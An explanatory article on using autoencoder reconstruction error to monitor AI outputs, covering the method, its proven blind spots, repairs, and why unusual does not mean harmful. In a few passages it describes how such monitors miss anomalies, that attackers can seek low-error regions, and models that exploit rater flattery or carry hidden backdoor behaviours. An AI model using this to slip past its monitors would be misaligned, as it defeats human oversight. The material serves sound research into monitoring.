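# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an anomaly score for AI outputs, and what malware detection shows about false positives and drift

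## Autoencoders, anomaly scores and the task of monitoring AI outputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. It is often used for anomaly detection, which means finding items that differ from most of the data. Engineers train the network only on normal examples and then treat poor reconstruction as a sign that an input is unusual. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites applications in factory inspection, medical imaging, predictive maintenance and video surveillance. Computer security specialists have used the method for years to look for malware and break-ins. More recently, researchers have applied it and related methods to AI systems, where they hope to catch unusual answers, actions or internal states before they do damage.

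### Encoder, bottleneck, decoder

The network's encoder maps an input of $n$ numbers to a code of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is smaller than $n$. Its decoder maps the code back to $n$ numbers, called the reconstruction. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Because the code is shorter than the input, it cannot retain everything, so the network learns to preserve mainly the regularities that the training examples share and loses other detail.

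The usual measure of how well this went is the mean squared error between an input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Training adjusts the network's weights until this error is small on average over the training examples. After training, the same formula gives the anomaly score of any new input.

As a small example, suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, and in normal data the two numbers are always equal, as in (1,1), (2,2) or (5,5). Every normal point then lies on the diagonal line through (1,1). The encoder can compress each pair to a one-number code, its average, and the decoder outputs that number twice, which projects the point onto the diagonal. The input (2,2) has the code 2, is reconstructed as (2,2) and scores 0. The input (3,1) also has the code 2 and is reconstructed as (2,2). Each coordinate is off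 by 1, so the mean squared error, which is the score, is 1. In general, a pair $(a,b)$ scores $(a-b)^2/4$, which depends only on the point's distance from the diagonal and not on its position along it.

Bouman and Heskes recount that an autoencoder with only linear layers can at best project data onto the directions that principal component analysis would pick. Principal component analysis is a classical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. With non-linear layers, an autoencoder can fit a curve or a curved surface instead of a straight line.

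A working detector has the same structure but uses more numbers. In *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs*, Mohammed, Anuar and colleagues (2026) looked for slow, stealthy intrusions in records of what each process on a computer had done. They turned each record into a sentence, such as one saying that a process started a command shell, connected to a network address and changed the file that lists user accounts. A pre-trained language model then converted the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Their encoder reduces those 768 numbers to 512 and then to 128, and the decoder expands them back to 512 and then to 768. They trained the autoencoder for fifteen passes over the data.

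None of that training data came from attacks. Security researchers often call this benign-only training "zero-positive" learning, and older machine-learning papers use the term "one-class classification". It is appealing because normal behaviour is plentiful, while examples of the behaviour a defender wants to detect are scarce or do not exist yet. In the records that Mohammed and colleagues used, one of the Linux sets holds 100 attacks among 279,369 processes, and the BSD set holds 11 among 224,624.

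### From a score to an alarm

In the standard design, the system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold $T$. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this design for security software. Someone has to choose $T$ beforehand, because the network does not determine it. The error is also not a probability, so an input that scores 4 is not necessarily four times as likely to be bad as one that scores 1.

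Engineers usually set $T$ from normal data. They run the trained autoencoder over normal inputs held back from training and pick a high quantile of the errors, such as the value that 99% of them stay below. In the diagonal example, if 99% of slightly noisy normal points scored under 0.25, meaning that their two coordinates differed by less than 1, a threshold of 0.25 would flag (3,1) and pass (2,2). *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that watch reinforcement-learning agents (programs trained by trial and error to act in an environment), sets most of its thresholds at a high percentile of clean scores. For one detector it uses a stricter threshold, the highest score on any held-out clean step.

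The quantile recipe needs no harmful examples, and it fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, at least for data that resemble the held-back set. Some other recipes need bad examples as well as good ones. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), which presents a detector for faulty plans by AI agents, used the threshold that worked best on a validation set of good and bad plans, and had to use the language model GPT-5 to generate the bad ones.

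Moving $T$ trades one kind of mistake for the other. A lower threshold catches more harmful items and bothers more harmless ones.

### Counting the mistakes

A table of invented counts fixes the vocabulary. Suppose a detector watches 10,000 outputs of an AI system, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
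| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Alert precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the alerts are false despite the 1% false positive rate. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is 1%. Accuracy is of little use at such a low base rate, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, while this one is right 98.8% of the time.

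F1 rolls precision and the detection rate into a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

For the table, this gives an F1 of 0.57. One of the baselines in *Trajectory Guard*, a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic variant of the autoencoder), had a precision of 0.86 and a detection rate of 0.57, which give an F1 of 0.69. F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless outputs in the test data. With the same detection and false positive rates, the detector in the table would have an F1 of 0.88 on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs.

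The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from a level where the detector flags nothing to one where it flags everything. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. Because AUROC compares pairs, the base rate doesn't affect it. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many of a detector's alerts would be true.

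### Why malware defenders wanted a detector of the unusual

Monitoring for abnormal behaviour long predates neural networks' use for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a 1980 technical report by James P. Anderson. Anderson considered the masquerader, an intruder who works under someone else's account. The intruder adds activity to that account, so the audit records should show signs such as use at strange hours, too many sessions, too much data read, or odd patterns of access to programs and files. Dorothy Denning and others built on this during the 1980s, and two strategies emerged. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. What Axelsson calls policy detection looks for behaviour that has been defined in advance as undesirable.

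Signature matching is a common way to detect known threats. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2007, defines a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat", such as an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. Matching is simple and works very well on threats already catalogued, but if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches.

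In the same guide, anomaly detection starts from a profile of normal activity. For example, if web traffic normally makes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, a much larger share would trigger an alert. Malware that sends thousands of emails or opens hundreds of connections stands out from such a profile even if nobody has seen it before. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji had built much finer-grained profiles in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). They recorded the requests that UNIX programs make to the operating system, both by running each program in as many normal ways as they could and by tracing it in live use, and found that short sequences of these requests separated normal from abnormal behavior well. An autoencoder learns the profile through training. Mittag and colleagues credit Sakurada and Yairi with pioneering its use for anomaly detection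 in 2014.

New malware has not become rarer since. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the security company counted an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. Attackers can now have a language model write a tool for a single break-in. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an apparently machine-written script that the security firm Huntress recovered from an incident on June 3, 2026. The script mapped the users, computers and groups on the victim's network. Since it was a one-off, no signature for it could have existed. The rest of the intrusion (stolen credentials, a remote login, tools left in a common Windows folder) followed a familiar pattern, which is why the article recommends watching behaviour.

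### The same wish for AI systems

A company that runs a language model is in a similar position. It can write rules or train classifiers for the kinds of bad behaviour it has already seen, but it also wants to catch new kinds. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) write in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that a capable model may respond to cues its supervisors do not notice. The company cannot write rules against such cues. In the paper's example, a model may pick up on how flattery sways the people who rate its answers, while those people are unaware of being swayed.

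Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea that Johnston and colleagues attribute to Paul Christiano, looks for abnormal processing inside the model without assuming what triggered it. Most work on backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model) typically assumes that the trigger is a rare codeword or some pattern in the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of efforts to explain how neural networks compute, describes the hope of flagging a model that acts "for abnormal reasons" even when nobody can describe those reasons.

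Speed also matters. A second language model can judge every plan that an agent makes, but in Advani's tests three such judges took between 557 and 735 milliseconds per plan, while *Trajectory Guard*, which is built around an autoencoder, took 32 milliseconds.

An autoencoder needs a list of numbers, so someone must choose what to turn into numbers. For AI systems there are three main candidates.

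Text is the most accessible kind of AI output to monitor. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) compares anomaly detectors on text embeddings, for use in detecting spam, fraud and misinformation and in content moderation. The same procedure could be applied to a chatbot's answers.

A trajectory is the sequence of steps and tool calls that an agent takes on a task. In one normal trajectory from Advani's data, a telecom assistant checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline number. In the corrupted version, the assistant also searches for new applications to download, a step that is reasonable by itself but unrelated to this task. For the reinforcement-learning agents that Mittag and colleagues study, a trajectory records the state, action and reward at each moment, and the detector scores each moment separately.

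Activations, the internal numerical state of a network while it processes an input, are available only to someone with access to the model. Johnston and colleagues record them on trusted prompts and measure how far later activations deviate from them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a method closer to an autoencoder. It trains a reference model, on benign prompts only, to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The reference model has not been trained to imitate any hidden behaviour, so the mismatch should be large when the suspect model runs one. This mismatch is effectively a reconstruction error, with a second language model in place of the autoencoder.

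### The argument for the method

The case for monitoring an AI system by reconstruction error comes down to four premises:

1. Unusual inputs reconstruct badly.
2. Harmful outputs are unusual in the features that the detector scores.
3. The detector flags harmless outputs so seldom that most alerts are true.
4. All of this stays true as use changes.

If unusual inputs reconstruct badly and harmful outputs are unusual, harmful outputs will tend to score high, and a threshold will catch many of them. The remaining two premises concern whether anyone can run the detector day after day.

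Mittag and colleagues say reconstruction-based detection operates on the premise that autoencoders reconstruct unusual inputs badly. This premise has nothing to do with harm, and researchers can test it on images or engine readings.

The premise that harmful outputs are unusual is an empirical claim, and it has to name the features used to describe the outputs, because the same output can be ordinary in some features and rare in others. Mohammed and colleagues give the example of an administrator resetting a password and an intruder gaining extra privileges. The two may leave log entries with similar words in similar proportions, so a detector that counts words could find neither unusual. They chose embeddings, hoping that a representation of meaning would distinguish the two.

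Bayes' theorem shows that whether most alerts are true depends on the base rate as much as on the detector, and this affects how the person receiving the alerts responds to them. Axelsson describes a small site with one security officer, who probably has other duties too, and expects that a run of false alarms would soon lead the officer to ignore them all.

Han and colleagues use the term normality shift for changes in the normal data after training. On a computer network, the shift can come from a software patch, a new device or a new protocol. In a deployed AI system, it happens when users make new kinds of request, developers connect new tools, or the company replaces the model with a newer one. The autoencoder still models normal use as it was in the training data.

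## When reconstruction error tracks unusualness and when it does not

Premise 1, that unusual inputs reconstruct badly, fails in the two-number example because the score does not depend on how far along the diagonal a point sits. Suppose the training data run from (1,1) to (5,5). The input (100,100) is far outside that range, yet the encoder gives it the code 100, the decoder returns (100,100) and the score is 0. The point (5,4), a normal point with some noise, scores 0.25.

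Bouman and Heskes call this out-of-bounds reconstruction. They revisit a 1988 analysis by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp, prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has this problem, and then look for it in non-linear ones.

### The proof for linear autoencoders

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA). Each input is a row $x$ of $n$ numbers, with the average of the training data subtracted. The columns of the $n \times d$ matrix $V$ are the $d$ directions that PCA keeps. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so $V^TV = I$, the identity matrix. The code for $x$ is $xV$, and its reconstruction is $xVV^T$.

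Now take any list $c$ of $d$ numbers and form the input $a = cV^T$. All such inputs together make up the learned subspace, the flat surface that the kept directions span. Reconstructing $a$ gives

$$aVV^T = c\,(V^TV)\,V^T = cV^T = a$$

so the error is zero, whatever numbers $c$ contains.

It remains to show that such points can lie far from the data. Take a training point $x$, drop it onto the subspace and slide it along by $c$, which gives $a = xVV^T + cV^T$. This point is still in the subspace, so its error is still zero. The drop and the slide are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

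$$\|x - a\|^2 = \|x - xVV^T\|^2 + \|c\|^2 \geq \|c\|^2$$

and $c$ can be as long as one likes. Sliding away from one training point might bring $a$ closer to another. Bouman and Heskes therefore start from the outer boundary of the projected data and slide outward, which takes $a$ away from all the training points at once.

A linear autoencoder does no better than PCA here. At its optimum, the encoder is $VC$ and the decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$, for some invertible matrix $C$. In their product, $C$ cancels and leaves $VV^T$, the same matrix as in PCA. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, only re-centre the data.

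Every such detector gives the lowest possible score to some inputs arbitrarily far from anything normal, but the proof doesn't establish how often such inputs occur.

### Beyond the data and between clusters

Practical autoencoders are non-linear, most often because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces that meet where units switch on or off. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch and the network stays on a single linear piece. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) states this as a lemma. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) had already traced a related fault in classifiers to the same piecewise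 linearity.

ReLU networks seem to become nearly linear close enough to the training data for it to matter. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the predictions straightened almost as soon as inputs left the training range. Straight lines fitted the predictions there with a coefficient of determination above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved that, for two-layer networks under idealised training, the deviation from a straight line at distance $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Their networks predicted a single number instead of reconstructing their inputs as autoencoders do, but they used the same kind of layers.

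Once the network is linear, the fault from the proof can come back, with the error staying low wherever the outermost linear piece maps points roughly onto themselves. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions. They found an area well outside the cloud where reconstruction was near-perfect and errors were lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. A deeper network trained on a banana-shaped cloud had the same problem. Far from the data, the encoder and decoder may not match exactly, so a low-error region can end instead of continuing forever as it does in a fully linear autoencoder.

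Sigmoid units, which flatten out at high and low inputs, did better in this respect. The sigmoid autoencoder fitted the single cloud and did not extend past it. But deep sigmoid networks are hard to train, and they also have trouble when the normal data form more than one cluster.

An autoencoder can give low error to points that lie between clusters of normal data. Suppose normal points lie on the diagonal, either between (1,1) and (2,2) or between (8,8) and (9,9). The input (5,5) belongs to neither group, but a linear autoencoder gives it a score of 0 because it lies on the line that joins them. A non-linear network can learn a curve instead, but the curve still has to connect the two groups. In Bouman and Heskes's two-cluster test, the sigmoids that served each cluster overlapped in the middle and left a band of low error there. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh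 and Park, 2021) reports the same problem with eight clusters, where a conventional autoencoder gave small errors to points in the gaps.

### Constructed digits

Bouman and Heskes tested whether any of this happens with real data, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder (the usual kind for images) to compress each image of a 4, 5 or 7 into a code of only two numbers. Because the code was so short, they could search the whole latent space, the space of possible codes. They decoded each point on a grid in that space into an image, ran the image through the autoencoder and recorded the error.

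Decoding a point far from the codes of the training digits produced an image that shared some features with the digits but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these errors must be sums over pixels, not means.) An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 gave a similar result at the border between the two classes, where a blend of both digits had an error of 0.022 and the lowest training error was 1.61. No threshold could flag either image without also flagging every image its autoencoder was trained on.

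These gaps look worse than they would in a typical detector. A two-number code is very short for handwriting, so the real digits reconstruct poorly, while the constructed images came from the decoder and are therefore the kind it can produce. Low error was also correct in one of the empty regions, at the edge of the 1s, because the images there were slanted 1s, which anyone would accept as normal.

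The fault was also erratic, which is more worrying for a user. Whether Bouman and Heskes could easily find it depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. In some runs, low-error regions vanished after one epoch (a pass over the training data) and reappeared after the next. Someone with only normal data can't tell whether their network has the fault, because it doesn't show up in the errors on that data. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for constructed anomalies before relying on a detector. For longer codes, where a grid search is impractical, they suggest using an optimiser to look for low-error images directly.

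Another precaution is to train several networks. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) used ten and singled out the objects that had large errors in several of them. All ten produced similar distributions of error, which the study treats as support for the score. Such agreement guards against one unlucky random seed, but it is weaker evidence that the high-scoring objects are unusual, since networks of the same design can all fail in the same way.

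### Contaminated data and simple inputs

So far we have assumed clean training data. In practice the data may contain unnoticed anomalies, and training then lowers the error on those too. Bouman and Heskes cite several earlier studies in which autoencoders fairly easily learned to reconstruct the anomalies in their training sets, which made them useless as detectors. But *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018), an early application to particle collisions, found little difference between training on pure background and training on data that also contained the signal. A few anomalies contribute little to the average error, so if they are also hard to reconstruct, the network may never learn to do it.

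For the same reason, the detector can miss anomalies that are easy to reconstruct. Yoon and colleagues trained a conventional autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and tested it on images from other sources. Its AUROC was a perfect 1.0 on pure noise, but 0.175 on photographs of house numbers and 0.006 on plain grey squares. The last figure means that a grey square scored higher than a normal photograph in fewer than one pair in a hundred. Grey squares look very different from the training photographs, but they have so little detail that the autoencoder reconstructs them with little error.

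Inputs can also be easy to reconstruct because their values are small. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that shorter feature vectors tend to have smaller squared errors, and proposes dividing the error by the length of the input vector. This removes the advantage of size, but inputs with simple patterns presumably still have low errors.

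An autoencoder may also reconstruct an anomaly well because it consists of familiar parts. When Yoon and colleagues trained on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly, the average AUROC was 0.677. It was 0.537 for a held-out 9, which they note looks much like a 4 laid over a 7, and only 0.131 for a held-out 1. Detection was much better in the reverse arrangement. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies, and their plain autoencoder averaged 0.962. The two studies used different networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference makes sense because an autoencoder trained on more varied normal data can reconstruct more from what it has learned.

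### Normal inputs that score high

A preference for simple inputs also produces the opposite error. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (Finke, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated both errors with one experiment. Particle colliders produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that physicists can draw as 40-by-40-pixel images. Jets from light quarks and gluons, called QCD jets, are mostly one bright spot, while jets from top quarks tend to have three prongs.

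An autoencoder trained on QCD jets detected top jets well, as earlier work had reported. Finke and colleagues then trained the same design on 100,000 top jets and used it to detect QCD jets, and it did worse than chance. Their figures for the two tasks together imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for detecting top jets and 0.37 for detecting QCD jets. In the second task, top jets mostly had higher reconstruction error than QCD jets, even though the network was trained only on top jets.

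They traced this to what the network had learned. After about 100 epochs, it reproduced the four brightest pixels of an example jet very well but failed to reproduce most of the dimmer ones. Errors rose with the number of non-zero pixels, and top jets have more of these. The network therefore seemed good at finding top jets in large part because its score measured complexity. Long but valid trajectories of AI agents can score high for a similar reason.

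Taking the fourth root of each pixel's brightness, so that dim pixels counted for more, brought both directions close to 0.7, which was a large drop for the original task. None of the swapped detectors with altered brightness beat a trivial rule that flagged jets with few non-zero pixels. Finke and colleagues suggest routinely swapping the normal and anomalous classes when testing an anomaly detector, but warn that a good result both ways doesn't guarantee that it will work on a third kind of anomaly.

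Some normal inputs score high because of the shape of the data rather than its complexity. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, trained an autoencoder on points evenly spaced around a circle. It compressed each point to one number, which is enough to specify the point's angle. These codes lie on a line, which has two ends, while a circle has none, so the network has to cut the circle somewhere. Neighbours on either side of the cut get codes from opposite ends of the line. Because the network is continuous, the codes must pass through all the values in between over a very short arc, and points on that arc are reconstructed at positions scattered around the circle. Their errors were about 1,000 times the typical error, although nothing about the points was unusual.

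The network punctured the sphere at one point, for the same reason that no flat map can show the whole globe without tearing or distorting it. When Batson and colleagues removed a band around the equator from the training data, the puncture was usually at one point on the equator, and the network reconstructed the rest of the missing band with low error.

This matters in physics because collisions that produce a fixed number of particles form a space with the topology of a sphere. Batson and colleagues staged a mock search for a new particle that would show up as extra events near one particular mass. They trained an autoencoder on simulated events outside a window around that mass, then tested it on events inside the window. Its errors on the new events were almost identical to its errors on ordinary ones. At the one threshold they calculated, it flagged 0.074% of the new events and roughly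 0.033% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary events with the highest errors were close to the edge of the window. Making the code longer or shorter did not help. They also report that in the LHC Olympics, a contest on simulated collider data, no autoencoder found the true anomalies before the organisers revealed them, and several flagged anomalies in data that contained none.

If the shape of the data is known, the latent space can be designed to match it. In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) built autoencoders whose codes lie on spheres and related surfaces, and separated anomalies significantly better in simulated top-quark decays. Particle physicists can work out the right surface from conservation laws. It is hard to see how to determine one for system logs or text.

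### Repairs

Checking the code would catch the input (100,100), because its code is 100 and the training codes run from 1 to 5. In *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026) compared scores based on reconstruction error and on codes, using simulated light spectra of planets outside the solar system. They trained on atmospheres with almost no carbon dioxide and treated carbon-dioxide-rich ones as anomalies. With little noise, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.998. At five times the noise it fell to 0.791, while the distance from a spectrum's code to the nearest of ten cluster centres still had an AUROC of 0.954. Noise adds to every spectrum's reconstruction error because the autoencoder cannot compress it, but the encoder presumably averages much of it out of the code. CADE, a method for spotting malware unlike its training data, also measures distance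 between codes.

But many inputs share a code. The point (3,1) has the ordinary code 2, so latent distance misses this anomaly, while reconstruction error catches it. Some designs combine the two measures and catch both (3,1) and (100,100). They still miss anomalies that have both a low reconstruction error and an ordinary code. Bouman and Heskes's blend of 0 and 1 comes close to this, with a tiny error and a code at the border of two normal classes. They conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the latent space do not always work.

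Gong and colleagues built an autoencoder that reconstructs each input from a memory, a fixed number of stored codes that training turns into prototypes of normal data. The network compares the input's code with every stored code and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It then sets small weights to zero, rescales the rest and gives the decoder the weighted average of the stored codes instead of the input's own code. If the stored codes in the diagonal example all lie between 1 and 5, so does any average of them, and (100,100) can come out as (5,5) at best, with a score of at least 9,025. One such network, trained on 5s, reconstructed a handwritten 9 as a 5 of roughly the same shape.

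Setting small weights to zero makes it harder for the network to assemble an anomaly from many memories. It doesn't rule this out, since an average of two distant memories can still fall in the gap between clusters. Across tests, the memory improved modestly on a plain autoencoder, from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a set of surveillance videos. Yoon and colleagues object that a network restricted to its memories may also reconstruct new normal inputs badly, and Bouman and Heskes call the loss of reconstruction ability severe.

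Yoon and colleagues' own repair goes to the root of the matter, which is that ordinary training rewards low error on normal data and never penalises low error anywhere else. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy and defines a probability density from it:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)/T}}{\Omega}$$

Here $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal to 1. Because the total is fixed, any region of low error away from the data takes probability from the data, so training to make the data more probable raises the error in that region. In each round, the algorithm lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples from the network's own density. To find these samples, it starts from images the decoder can produce and takes a random walk towards low error. In effect, training repeatedly finds inputs like Bouman and Heskes's constructed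 digits and raises their error.

On the tests above, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 0.963 for grey squares, from 0.175 to 0.920 for house numbers, and from 0.677 to 0.955 on average over held-out digits.

The CMS Collaboration's *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) then applied the method to a harder problem at the Large Hadron Collider. It looks for semivisible jets, which are hypothetical sprays of particles in which some are dark matter and escape the detector. Against a simulated background of top-quark events, a plain autoencoder's AUROC was close to 0.5, and shrinking its code from six numbers to as few as two made no difference. The AUROC was higher early in training and fell as the autoencoder got better at reconstructing the background.

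The normalised autoencoder failed differently. Its training objective is the error on real data minus the error on the network's own samples, and training could keep lowering the objective by increasing the second term without limit. A modified objective stopped this, but after about 4,000 epochs detection began to decline while the two errors stayed equal, so the objective did not show when the decline began. The team could see the decline only because they had simulated signals to test on, which a real search for unknown signals would lack.

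They compared the training data with the network's samples directly, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Training to minimise this distance was stable, and detection was best when the distance was at its minimum, so the user can tell when to stop training without any labelled anomalies. Calculating the distance takes up about 90% of the computing time for each training batch and can make training ten times slower than for a normalised autoencoder, though scoring new inputs takes no more computation than before. Each jet in this test consisted of eight numbers, while the log embeddings that Mohammed and colleagues scored have 768, so both the random walk and the distance calculation would have to work in many more dimensions.

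### Where the score works

The researchers who document these failures mostly accept that reconstruction error often works. The CMS Collaboration writes that the usual reasoning "holds for many practical applications". Plain autoencoders did well in several of the studies above. On KDDCUP99, an old benchmark of network connections, the one Gong and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.934, compared with 0.964 for the version with a memory. Most records in that dataset are attacks, so by convention the attacks are treated as normal and the detector looks for harmless traffic. Bouman and Heskes did not find the fault in every network they trained.

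The geometry of a linear autoencoder gives a reason to expect this. If the autoencoder compresses 768 numbers to 128, on average only a sixth of the squared size of a random disturbance to a normal input lies within the learned subspace, and the other five sixths show up as error. The blind region in the proof is infinitely long but thin, so a random disturbance is unlikely to land in it. This fits the perfect scores on random noise.

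The defence is weaker for anomalies that are not random. A held-out digit shares strokes with the other digits, and a new particle obeys the same conservation laws as known ones, so both tend to fall in regions that the network reconstructs well. Bouman and Heskes add that an attacker can deliberately search for these regions.

Finke and colleagues are not very worried about bias as long as the user knows which way it points. Someone who only wants to find jets more complex than the background can make use of the preference for simple images, and such a detector should also tolerate some contamination in its training data. But it would miss other signals, such as jets from a strongly interacting dark sector, which they say it could not flag at all.

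## Unusual, out-of-distribution and harmful are different properties

Even an autoencoder with none of these faults, whose error was high for every unusual input and low for every ordinary one, would be a poor monitor if harmful outputs looked ordinary. Premise 2 relies on harmful outputs looking unusual, an assumption that is easy to miss because "anomaly" is commonly used for both properties. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) opens with a list of names for an anomaly that includes "unusual", "rare", "faulty" and "malicious".

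### Definitions

An item is unusual if items like it are rare among normal data. Ruff and colleagues write $p^+(x)$ for the probability density of normal data and define the set of anomalies as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \leq \tau\}$$

where $\tau$ is a small cut-off and $x$ is the item's list of features.

An item is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Its features may not show this difference. For example, a thief with a stolen card can buy the same groceries at the same shop as the card's owner.

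An item is harmful if it causes damage or breaks a rule made to prevent damage. What counts as harmful can depend on the setting. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* that the definition of "malicious" differs between networks.

Ruff and colleagues use cats to explain the difference between rarity and origin. If the normal data are cats, a dog comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an unlikely draw from the same distribution, and a new breed means the distribution has changed. Essentially the same methods detect all three, so users can't tell from a high score which one caused it.

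*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematical reason. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence that $x$ is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the training data. Normal data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

In their example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$. Among normal data, the value −3 is about twelve times rarer than the value 2, so a detector of rare values would flag −3 first. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0003 at −3. The value −3 is very unusual, but it almost certainly came from the normal source, because the foreign source produces it even less often.

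A more accurate model of normal data doesn't solve this. In the same example, a density model centred correctly on 0 has an AUROC of about 0.86, while one wrongly centred far below 0 gets close to 0.92. The wrong model gives larger values higher anomaly scores, and the foreign values happen to be larger. Li and colleagues saw something similar with real image features. As they made their model of the normal images worse, foreign images became easier to detect.

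### Five cases

The constructed cases below provide a counterexample to every claim that one of these properties implies another.

| Case | Unusual | Out-of-distribution | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly released harmless program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malware repackaged inside a popular app | No | Yes | Yes |
| User writing in a rare language | Yes | No | No |
| Fluent reply with a dangerous falsehood | No | No | Yes |
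| Fault that is common in the training data | No | No | Yes |

The new program might be a video editor built on a graphics library that no program in the training data used. It comes from a new source and looks unusual, but it does no damage.

An attacker can repackage a popular game as malware by adding a little code that steals text messages and uploading the result. Almost everything in the file is still the game, so the malware can look normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, describes a similar difficulty with live intrusions, where attackers may use otherwise legitimate operations, spread their activity over a long period or imitate normal behaviour.

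Suppose one in 50,000 of a chatbot's users writes in Faroese, both before and after the detector is trained. These conversations are in-distribution, but there are too few for the autoencoder to learn to reconstruct them well. If the company had instead launched its service in the Faroe Islands after training the detector, the conversations would also be out-of-distribution, but still harmless. Li and colleagues remark that for mild shifts like this, many users would prefer a system that handles the new input to one that only flags it.

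The dangerous falsehood could be a reply telling a parent to give a child ten times the safe dose of a medicine. It differs from a correct reply by one digit, and the same model wrote both in answer to the same sort of question.

The common fault might be a coding assistant's habit of leaving out a security check. If the company trains the detector on a month of ordinary use, the detector learns to reconstruct that habit well. Networks have the same problem. Rimmer and colleagues report that scanning, in which outsiders probe a network for weak points, now makes up a large part of background traffic. They also report a consensus that traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless someone cleans it, often by hand. Cleaning the training data would help with the coding fault, but not with the wrong dose, which looks ordinary even next to flawless data.

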